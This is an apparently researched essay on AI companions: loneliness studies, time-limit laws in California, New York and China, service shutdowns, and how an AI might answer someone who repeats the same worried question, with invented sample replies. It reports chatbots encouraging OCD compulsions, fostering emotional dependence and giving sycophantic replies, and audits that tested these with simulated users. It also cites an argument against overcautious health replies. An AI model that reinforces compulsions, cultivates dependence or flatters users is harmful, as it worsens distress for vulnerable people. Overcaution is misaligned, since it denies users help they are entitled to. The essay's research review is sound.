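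When Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains this by saying that social connection is a stable trait, while feelings of isolation change more easily. That is plausible, but a link that appears on one measure and not another could also be due to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore firmer than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Dunn also says it is still unknown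 whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) left a longer gap between surveys and gave a less definite answer. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. The sample probably overlaps with the team's earlier one, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those still using them intensively had lower wellbeing. But intensive use at the start had no detectable direct link with later wellbeing. If we add the direct link to the indirect one through continued intensive use, someone one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start would have wellbeing only about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later.

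Most of the connection is between use and wellbeing reported in the same survey. A person who lost her job in month ten might feel worse and talk to a chatbot more in month twelve, without either causing the other. The researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start, but that would not remove the effect of later events. They also did not test whether low wellbeing at the start led to heavier use, so the study can't show whether that effect is stronger than the effect of use on wellbeing.

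The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The most intensive users at the start were less likely to return, so the follow-up underrepresented the heavy users the study was about. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model, which can only partly make up for missing participants.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese students three times and found a more mixed pattern. Those who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. An AI could comfort a shy student in the short term but leave him less practised at talking to classmates.

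That interpretation depends on separating changes within a person from lasting differences between people. Some students may always be more anxious than others and always get more support from AI, without one leading to the other. The researchers tried a stricter model that makes this separation, but it did not produce a usable result.

Not all follow-up studies point to harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. Depression fell among both frequent and occasional users, so the amount of use may not have mattered much for depression. A smart speaker that plays music and gives reminders also provides a different kind of company from a chatbot that people talk to about their marriage.

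### Whether people talk more over time

Most of the records show stable or falling use. If Lipson is right about willpower, we would expect many users to talk to an AI more as the months pass.

*Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults with depression or anxiety who used Ash, an app built for mental health support. Average use fell from about 124 minutes a week in the first two weeks to 47 in weeks five and six and 14 in weeks seven to ten. By then, 57% of users had stopped having sessions. The fall wasn't only due to people leaving, because those who remained were also talking much less than people had at the start.

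Falling use does not always mean recovery. Among people who stopped within six weeks, 22.3% had improved first, as the good-enough level model predicts. The other 77.7% stopped without improving, perhaps because they found the app unhelpful, lost interest or went elsewhere.

Hull and colleagues found that depression and anxiety fell substantially among 305 users of the app Ash. In the two groups whose symptoms improved over the study, people improved more during fortnights when they used the app more. But Hull and colleagues had no comparison group and selected people who were unwell at the start, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the app. Feeling better could also have made people more willing to keep using it.

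Most of ChatGPT's heaviest voice users also did not have a growing share of conversations with signs of emotion. Phang and colleagues found that this share stayed level or fell for most people but rose steadily for a small group. They could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. So people who keep using a chatbot may grow closer to it even as average use falls. Lipson's prediction seems wrong for most users but could still be right for a minority whose experience doesn't show up in averages.

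### Time with other people

Heavy chatbot use would be more worrying if it replaced time with friends and family than if people would otherwise have spent that time alone, watching television for example.

In the longer Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues asked participants about in-person contact. People who used chatbots more intensively spent somewhat less time with others, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Once the researchers accounted for in-person contact, the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with chatbot use displacing time with other people.

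However, they asked about in-person contact only at the second survey, with one question about the previous week, so they can't show that anyone's contact with others had fallen. A man who moved to a new city, for example, may talk to a chatbot because he sees fewer people. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks is better evidence that AI use displaces in-person contact, since they then saw others in person more often. But few of them used AI mainly for emotional support.

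Gallup's survey of young people suggests that most of those who use AI as a companion also have friends. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to an extract from Gault's article in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one. They may see their friends less than they used to, which these figures don't measure.

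People were already talking less before modern chatbots existed. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed recordings from 22 studies with more than 2,000 people and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. A decline in conversation as chatbot use rose would therefore be weak evidence that one caused the other.

AI can also encourage contact with other people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used an AI to prepare for it, and the others used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Ash's users also reported that their contact with people outside their household rose from 1.4 occasions a week to 2.1 after ten weeks, although people often become more sociable as depression lifts.

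These results make it unlikely that AI has one fixed effect on human contact. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, describes displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the whole population. That seems right, though it is still unclear how many people are affected and how much contact they lose.

### What usage records can and cannot show

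Usage records can show patterns that people might not report, such as emotional conversations becoming more frequent or someone returning to the same worry several times a night. Surveys can add information missing from the records, such as whether that person has friends, feels lonely or is seeing a therapist. Together, they can describe who uses AI heavily and what they use it for.

Usage records and surveys can't show whether people who confide in AI would be better off with less access. If people who stopped using Character.AI turned out to be happier than those who continued, stopping might have helped them. But some may have found a partner, recovered from depression or started therapy, and then had less reason to talk to a chatbot. Forcing the others to stop wouldn't bring about any of those changes.

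Even with a year of daily mood scores and every conversation from the same users, researchers would still be comparing people who chose to cut down with people who chose not to. Only a randomised trial of limited access would remove that difference.

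## Time limits, break reminders and withdrawal of service

A company can limit access to an AI confidant without changing what the AI says. It can cap daily use, end each conversation after a fixed period, close the service at night, set a minimum age or show break reminders. It can also stop sending notifications that invite people back.

These measures affect different parts of dose. A cap of two hours a day wouldn't stop Ben, because his six conversations on a Thursday night add up to one hour. A limit on the length of each conversation probably wouldn't either, since each lasts ten minutes. Closing the service at 10 p.m. would stop him, but it would also shut out someone who needs help only during an occasional panic attack at night. A minimum wait between conversations would lengthen his twelve-minute gaps, but the main rules on AI companions in California, New York and China do not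 require one.

### Legal limits in late 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | Timing | What the company must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are under 18 | Every 3 hours of continuing use | Remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | In force, but due for repeal |
| New York, companion law | All users | At the start, then every 3 hours of continuing use | Tell them they are not talking to a human | In force |
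| China, Interim Measures | All users | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Remind them to watch how long they spend | In force |
| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | 1 hour per session and 2 hours per day | Stop the chat, unless a parent has changed the setting | Signed, but limits start on 1 July 2027 |

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes its break reminder a default setting, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A stricter earlier version would have required a notice every three hours for all users and made companies take steps to stop their chatbots encouraging heavier use, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

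New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025), the first notice need not appear more than once a day. The governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting, lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use", but they don't have to mention stopping or taking a break. They also might not discourage confiding, since people in the experiment Grohol cites confided in a computer agent they knew was a machine.

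China's rules came into force on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and question-answering tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Services must show the two-hour reminder to every user, whether or not they show signs of dependence, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Just Security also describes the reminder as applying regardless of age, though Latham & Watkins' summary could give the impression that it is only for users who show signs of dependence. Services must show users who seem dependent an additional pop-up saying that an AI wrote the replies.

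Chinese companies must also end the service promptly when a user asks to stop, and may not prolong the conversation. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They must provide a mode for minors with optional time limits, though the rules do not specify how long those should be.

Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is much stricter than any of these reminders. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The bill's text, published by CalMatters (2026), sets the two time limits as defaults that only a parent can change, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are also off by default. Companies must take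 reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

The limits leave gaps. The daily cap covers only chatbots under one company's control, so a teenager who reaches it can move to a competitor's. The text doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session begins. A 17-year-old with Ben's habits would stay within both limits. The time limits also have no exception for a child in distress, although companies must separately refer children at risk to crisis services. LifeLine International advises crisis lines against discretionary limits because they could do harm.

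The caps may also affect adults. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that a company must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. If a company applied them to everyone, adults would be limited to two hours a day until the company knew they were adults. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers some general assistants as well as companion apps.

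Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's protections for them when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own limits and reminders don't start until 1 July. Nothing in the published text delays the deletion. Unless companies keep the old reminders voluntarily, young Californians could have fewer protections in early 2027 than they do now.

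### What companies have done

OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to take a break during long sessions in August 2025, and a month later it let parents set quiet hours when their teenager cannot use the service. The reminders came about three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued the company, so they are slight evidence against Lipson's view that companies will not limit use voluntarily, though a reminder that users can dismiss costs a company very little.

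Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI also supported Adam's Law. A company that limits use on its own may lose customers to competitors, but a legal cap applies to its competitors too. Regulation could therefore solve part of the problem that Lipson describes, although he expects regulation to fail.

Character.AI went further with minors, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and reduced the limit in stages. The company was already facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, so this fits Lipson's prediction that companies add limits only under pressure.

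Some dedicated apps limit the length of each session. Mental, for example, lets users choose a session length. Like a therapist's appointment, each session has a planned end, but a user can start another straight away.

### Whether reminders and caps work

No published trial appears to have tested break reminders or time caps on an AI confidant. The closest experiment, by Zhao and colleagues, had ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks, but few of them had been using it for emotional support. The other evidence is indirect and comes from studies of phones, games and gambling. People may respond differently to an interruption while describing a bereavement than while watching videos.

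Reminders that people can dismiss seem to do little. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could bypass by entering a code. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, their average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

*Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. After the message was introduced, about nine times as many people stopped at that point as before, but they were still only about 1% of those who reached it. Break reminders every two or three hours could likewise help a few users of an AI confidant and leave most heavy use unchanged.

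Limits that people choose for themselves have done better. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Over twelve weeks, people who could set daily limits on their own apps spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media and similar apps, a fall of about 16%. This partly supports Lipson's doubts about willpower, because many people evidently used their phones more than they wanted to. But it also suggests that people will restrict themselves if they can decide in advance, without anyone taking access away.

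Mandatory limits are easier to evade than they seem. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming afterwards. Their data did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. for about a decade, and Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) concluded that the ban had little practical effect on internet use or sleep.

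Adam's Law is stronger than TikTok's limit in one important way, because a child can't lift the cap. Whether it works will depend on how well companies check ages. Eichen and Leong note that under the regulations proposed for users on web browsers, companies couldn't simply ask people their age, but could use methods such as facial age estimation and identity documents.

A cap that reduced use would not necessarily improve anyone's life, just as fewer calls to a helpline do not show that a caller is better off. An evaluation would therefore need to measure more than minutes of use. California's staggered start gives researchers a chance to do this. They could survey teenagers in California and in states without caps before July 2027 and again a year later, measuring sleep, loneliness, distress and use of other chatbots. They could also compare Californian teenagers just under 18 with those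 just over. Neither comparison would be as convincing as a randomised trial.

### How the legal numbers compare with the evidence

No study appears to have found that problems begin at one, two or three hours of use. When researchers found signs of attachment or distress, people were often using AI for much less time.

Kirk and colleagues found that separation distress rose among people who talked to an AI for at most 3.3 hours over four weeks. A teenager who used the full allowance under Adam's Law would spend 56 hours with a chatbot in that time, about 17 times as long. In the study of Mental, the most anxious group averaged 172 minutes over their whole recorded use of the app, less than the three hours of continuing use that lead to a single repeat notice in New York.

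In Sahandi and Banks's survey of heavier users, someone one standard deviation above the average would spend 13 hours a week with their companion. That is about 1 hour 51 minutes a day, which is also within California's daily cap, though only just. Even if they did all of a day's talking in one sitting, they would finish more than an hour before the first three-hour reminder.

The three-hour notices therefore reach only people with very long sessions, and the two-hour cap mainly affects the heaviest users. That may be reasonable if the aim is to catch extreme cases, such as a teenager who talks to a chatbot through most of the night. But the limits seem to be based on a judgement about what is excessive, because no research has shown that harm starts at any of them.

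A lower number would not solve the problem, since the studies of Mental and Character.AI users suggest that the amount of use is a poor guide to who is struggling. A measure based on timing, such as repeated conversations about the same worry within an hour, would better match the pattern Lipson describes. But it would require the company to analyse what people say, which many users would find more intrusive than a timer.

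### When access ends suddenly

Limits are meant to protect people from too much access, but losing access can also hurt them. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, by Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), reports that users described loss and mourning when the companion app Replika removed some intimate features. For *Deletion, departure, death*, Jaime Banks (2024) questioned users of another app, Soulmate, as it was closing. Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief like that after a death.

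A general assistant can change similarly. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 without warning. Many paying customers protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for them within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

Kelly and colleagues classify such events by whether the company planned the change and whether it told users in advance. Both removals of GPT-4o were planned, but only the second was announced in advance. Unplanned changes can come with a brief warning, as after a security incident, or with none, as when a server fails or a business collapses. Kelly and colleagues also count a large change in an AI's personality as a loss, even if the service still works, and call the result "zombie AI".

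Their model for a better ending is the last phase of psychotherapy, when therapist and client review progress and prepare to stop. In one interview study that they cite, clients who had agreed to end therapy felt ready and saw the ending as natural, while those whose counsellor ended it were more often disappointed and worried. For AI that provides mental health support, they recommend that companies:

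- tell people at the start that the service could end, and give a minimum period of notice with repeated reminders
- reduce support gradually while teaching people to manage alone, which they call "scaffold then fade"
- let people keep their conversations, along with a summary of the skills they practised and a plan for coping
- refer people to other help, and give those at high risk a longer transition with human support where possible

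If a gradual ending is impossible, they suggest a short closing conversation that explains what is happening, treats distress as understandable and reviews what the person has learned. They would still rather companies kept some form of access than ended it completely, even with careful planning.

These recommendations are sensible but mostly untested. Kelly and colleagues present no new data, and much of their evidence comes from human therapy, gaming and social media. They write that some Woebot users became depressed again after a two-week trial ended, but give no figures. They acknowledge that symptoms can return for several reasons, including ordinary relapse and a treatment with only short-lived benefits. Warning people at the start that the support will end could make it less effective, because they might hold back from relying on it. But Kelly and colleagues note that fewer people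 drop out of time-limited therapy than open-ended therapy.

If gradual reduction helps people manage alone, a company with no plans to close its service could also offer it to anyone who has improved, and let them choose the pace. Pirkis and colleagues proposed something similar for frequent callers. If a company reduced contact only when it ran out of money, its finances would determine the timing, and users might not be ready.

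China requires companies to tell users before closing a service or, if they can't, to publish a notice promptly. It also gives users the right to copy and delete their chat records, which covers part of what Kelly and colleagues want. The American laws mainly cover what happens during use.

Character.AI's bankruptcy, announced on 12 October 2026, shows how a sale can affect users even when the service survives. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults therefore seem likely to keep their chatbots, while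 a different company gains control of what they confided.

Adam's Law could also cause some sudden losses. A company that excludes minors avoids most of the law's duties, so some may close teenagers' accounts before July 2027 instead of building the required controls. Where teenagers can stay, a chatbot may stop remembering them unless a parent turns its memory back on. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to most outcomes over a month, but a teenager who has confided in the same chatbot for two years may notice the change much more. Companies could reduce the shock at little cost by telling young users several weeks ahead what will change, letting them save their conversations and helping them choose someone else to talk to.

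## How an AI should respond to someone who keeps returning

An AI can respond differently to a panic attack and to a fourth question about the same email, whereas a daily cap limits both in the same way. How the AI responds matters most when someone keeps seeking reassurance, because each answer may help prompt the next question.

### Why the relief fades

People with health anxiety (a persistent fear of being ill) or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) are especially likely to seek reassurance. People with OCD have unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and try to reduce the distress with repeated behaviours (compulsions). Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion, like checking a lock.

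*The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains why people keep asking for reassurance. A worried person asks someone whether the thing she fears is true. The answer makes it seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility to whoever gave it. Her anxiety falls for a while, but because she asked, she never finds out that nothing terrible would have happened without the answer. When the doubt returns, she asks again because asking relieved her anxiety last time.

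The theory is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is ambiguous. The same article describes a study by Starcevic and colleagues in which people who sought reassurance had more severe obsessions than those who did not, but severe obsessions may lead people to seek more reassurance. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* describes the subject as under-researched, possibly because researchers have lacked clear definitions of reassurance and support.

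Roughly, reassuring someone means speaking to whether their fear is true, while supporting them means helping them cope with not knowing. If a man asks for the tenth time whether his friend is angry, the reply "I'm sure she isn't" offers reassurance, and "This is a horrible feeling, and I'll sit with you until it eases" offers support.

Therapists can withhold an answer and still offer comfort. In exposure and response prevention, the standard behavioural treatment for OCD, patients face whatever triggers the obsession and resist the compulsion. If the compulsion is asking for reassurance, the therapist explains beforehand why she will stop answering, then responds to the patient's distress instead of the question. She can still answer new questions. A doctor who tells a patient that a scan was clear is giving him information, but by the fifth time she may be reinforcing his compulsion to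 ask.

### The loop with chatbots

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026), the most direct study of this loop with AI, analysed 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions involving AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or getting it to make decisions. Many knew they were performing a compulsion, and some asked how to stop. One found ChatGPT harder to resist than a web search because it dealt with the specifics of each worry.

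Some posters had started using AI to avoid burdening other people. One thought friends believed the OCD had improved, when the poster was now asking ChatGPT for reassurance instead. A clinician or relative who sees fewer requests for reassurance could make the same mistake.

The chatbots' replies were inconsistent. One poster reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions, and another that an AI had encouraged compulsions. One person found reassurance helpful because it always ended a spiral of worry. Barkhuff classified the posts alone and did not measure anyone's symptoms, and people who are struggling may be more likely to post. The study shows that the loop occurs with chatbots, but not how common it is or whether chatbots make OCD worse.

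Other recent work is mostly argument. In a 2026 theoretical paper cited by Vecchione and colleagues, Golden and Aboujaoude propose that general assistants may reinforce reassurance-seeking and avoidance. *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026), a clinician's opinion article in Psychiatric Times, recommends using chatbots to organise thoughts before a session or rehearse a hard conversation, but not to seek reassurance at every discomfort. No published study appears to have followed people over time to see whether reassurance from an AI makes them ask again sooner, as Lipson predicts.

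### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its assistant Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a description of how Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude should act differently if the person wants to improve their own abilities, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. It may support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about them "having other beneficial sources of support in their life".

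This standard fits reassurance-seeking well. The Reddit users who asked how to stop did not endorse their own reliance. Ben might find his six Thursday conversations necessary at 11 p.m. and regret them on Friday morning, so his answer could depend on when an AI asks him.

The equivalent document for ChatGPT's models is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

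Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage similar to Lipson's example. According to the passage, a model can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email and help the user reflect, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. A fifth question about the same email is one of those hard cases, because the user clearly wants an answer now but may not want one on reflection.

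In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to optimising for users' benefit instead of revenue or time on its services that does them no good. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes guiding people towards friends, family or a professional when appropriate. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, the company commits to having its models encourage "offline relationships and trusted resources" for teenagers.

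OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude might not always live up to its ideals.

### How models behave in tests

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI set those standards itself, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a fall from 10% of responses to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% are both 70% reductions.

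Anthropic's published wellbeing tests, described in *Protecting well being of users*, focus on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy. A model could do well on both and still respond to the same worry from a user every ten minutes.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest independent comparison of chatbots. In 810 conversations with nine chatbots, one language model played users with problems such as OCD, depression or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. Each simulated user also had an aim, such as getting reassurance or becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Other models scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

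Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Versions of Claude also played the users and judged the replies, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't describe current assistants.

Chatbots did better with users who wanted reassurance than with those who wanted any of the other five things, which might mean that they handle reassurance fairly well. Requests for emotional dependence produced some of the worst scores, and those scores rose faster as the conversation went on. Each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges, and the chatbots had no memory of earlier ones, so the test could not show whether a reply that looks harmless on the first night would be harmful on the twentieth.

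Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one safer reply could change the rest of a conversation. They took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, replaced the first such reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, scores were about 0.4 points lower than in the unaltered versions. The improvement was small, but it lasted, which is a reason to intervene early.

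Researchers don't always agree on what a good reply is. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a simulated teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and has already booked an appointment. She says that reassurance "helps for maybe twelve minutes" and asks for comfort, not solutions. For holding back from advice, GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 and GPT-5 scored 4.5. GPT-4.1 agreed to be a comforting voice, as she had asked. A therapist who treats OCD might worry that the same reply would keep her coming back for more reassurance.

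### Six possible responses

No published trial appears to have compared ways for an AI to respond to repeated reassurance-seeking. Researchers have tested two of the six responses below with people using AI, though for other purposes, and two more on AI models alone. The remaining two seem untested in either setting.

| Response | Closest evidence from human care | Closest evidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
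| Answer as before | Linked to worse OCD symptoms | Tests with simulated users |
| Name the pattern openly | Crisis-line guidance, untested | None |
| Turn to a skill | An established treatment for OCD | Trials of therapy chatbots with people |
| Agree on times and lengthen the gaps | Proposed for frequent callers, untested | None |
| Help the person reach others | A survey without a comparison group | One experiment with people |
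| Check for danger | Usual practice on crisis lines | Companies' tests of their models |

There is a case for answering as before. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that anxious people will keep seeking reassurance even when they know it doesn't help, that many have no therapist, and that an overcautious reply to a health question can frighten them further. Listing rare cancers in response to a harmless symptom does not help anyone tolerate uncertainty. But the paper also says that people with OCD or anxiety should avoid using AI for reassurance, so its argument supports giving a clear, calm answer the first time more than it supports repeating that answer a fifth time.

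Naming the pattern means telling the user that they keep asking the same question and that the relief doesn't last. LifeLine International advises crisis lines to talk openly with callers about how often they ring. The main objection is that people often know about the pattern already. Many of the Reddit users described their own compulsions accurately, and Vecchione and colleagues found that people who noticed their growing reliance on AI rarely stopped. A clumsy remark could also shame someone into opening a new chat or switching to another app. Naming the pattern is probably worth doing once, gently, if it leads to something else.

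The AI could suggest a skill, such as delaying the next question by ten minutes and noticing what happens to the anxiety. This response has the best evidence. Exposure and response prevention uses the same principle, and trials of Therabot and Woebot suggest that chatbots can teach therapeutic techniques to people with depression or anxiety. But those trials tested whole programmes, not whether a skill stops someone from repeatedly seeking reassurance. A skill can also become a new ritual if someone asks for the same breathing exercise twelve times a night. A user who wants comfort may feel dismissed if offered an exercise, so the AI should acknowledge her distress before suggesting one.

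The AI could also agree on contact times with the user and gradually lengthen the gaps, as Pirkis and colleagues proposed for frequent callers. Waiting until eight o'clock tomorrow, for example, would give an anxious person a chance to find that the worry fades without an answer. Smartphone users reduced their use when they could set their own limits, which suggests letting the user choose the schedule. One weakness is that the user can always turn to another chatbot. A rigid schedule could also discourage a user in danger from getting in touch, so it should apply only to the repeated question.

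Some evidence supports using AI to help people reach others. In the experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. But sending a person to her sister for the same reassurance would only continue the pattern with someone else. Barkhuff notes that OCD symptoms also tend to get worse when friends and relatives take part in compulsions. The AI would do better to suggest that she ask her sister for company, or for help resisting the urge to seek reassurance.

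The AI can check whether the person is safe each time they return. Crisis lines do this because someone who has called fifty times about loneliness may be suicidal on the fifty-first call. But if the AI asks about safety in every conversation, users may learn to dismiss the question. Someone with an obsessive fear of hurting people could also take it as a sign that they are dangerous, and then need reassurance. The AI should therefore look for signs of danger every time but ask directly only when it notices one, such as hopelessness, a recent loss or a change in how the person writes.

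These responses work best in combination. A reasonable order is to answer a new question properly, offer support without answering it again when the person repeats it, and suggest a skill and then a schedule if they keep asking. None of this should delay a response to danger.

### Three weeks of the same question

Suppose Farah corrected a colleague's figures in a meeting. That night she asks an AI whether he is angry with her, and she keeps asking about every ten minutes, twelve times in all. If she did this every night for three weeks, she would ask 252 times. The replies below are invented and untested.

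The AI answers her first question fully, telling her that he may be annoyed, but that correcting a figure politely is a normal part of the job and she could speak to him tomorrow if he seems cold. When she first returns, nothing new has happened, and the AI might reply: "I have nothing to add to what I said, and neither of us can know what he's thinking tonight. It sounds like not knowing is the hard part. What's it like at the moment?" With this reply, the AI stands by its first answer without repeating it and gives her a chance to mention anything she left out.

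By now she has asked the same question six times in about an hour. The AI could point out the pattern and offer a coping skill: "You've asked me this six times tonight, and the relief seems to last about ten minutes. I don't think a seventh answer would help for longer. Would you like to try leaving the question alone for fifteen minutes, then tell me whether the worry went up, went down or stayed the same?" If she says no, the AI can still talk with her about how she feels or about something else.

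When a user keeps returning to ask whether someone is angry, the AI eventually has good reason to stop guessing and suggest a plan. On the fourth night, it might say, "We've been over this about forty times in four nights, and I think my answers may be helping to keep it going. I'd like to stop guessing what he thinks, but I'm still happy to talk. Could we set aside ten minutes at eight tomorrow to decide what you want to do about it? If something new happens, or you feel unsafe, I wouldn't want you to wait until then."

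Farah might agree to talk about the conflict every evening for the rest of the first week, every other evening in the second, and twice in the third. Over those 17 nights, nine planned conversations would replace 204 questions and have a different purpose. In the first, she could draft a short message asking her colleague for a chat, and in the next she could describe how the chat went. If her colleague complained to their manager, that would be new information, and the AI should give her a full answer however many times she had asked before.

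She will probably break the plan. The AI could then reply briefly and warmly, without giving a verdict or scolding her, and remind her of the next agreed time. After three weeks, it should ask how she is sleeping, whether she has spoken to her colleague and how much the worry interferes with her day. If she feels no better, the AI should encourage her to see a doctor or therapist, since she may have an anxiety disorder or a real problem with bullying at work.

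The replies should be very different if Farah lives alone, has nobody to talk to, and writes on the first night that she can't see a reason to be here tomorrow. At her first return, the AI should set the meeting aside and ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If she is, it should ask whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out, and give her the number of a crisis line. If she might act on her thoughts soon, it should urge her to call emergency services. It can help her work out what to say on the call and keep replying until she reaches someone.

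At the fifth return, the AI should ask this Farah whether she got through to anyone, whether she can put some distance between herself and anything she might use to harm herself, and whether the danger has grown. It should not tell her that she is asking too often. At the fortieth, it might say: "You've got through four very hard nights. Are you having thoughts of suicide now? I'd like to help you arrange to see someone tomorrow, and you can keep writing to me tonight." The AI can stop speculating about her colleague, but it should not ask her to wait before making contact. It should put off any plan for longer gaps until she is safe and has other support.

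### Memory, choice and people with nobody else

An AI can count six questions in one conversation, but Farah may open a new chat each time. To notice her fortieth return, the AI needs a record linking her conversations over several nights. Anyone who gained access to that record, including a company that later bought the service, could learn that a user has a mental health problem. Privacy worries were also a common obsession in the posts that Barkhuff analysed. One person who had confessed to ChatGPT panicked when they realised the conversations could no longer be deleted.

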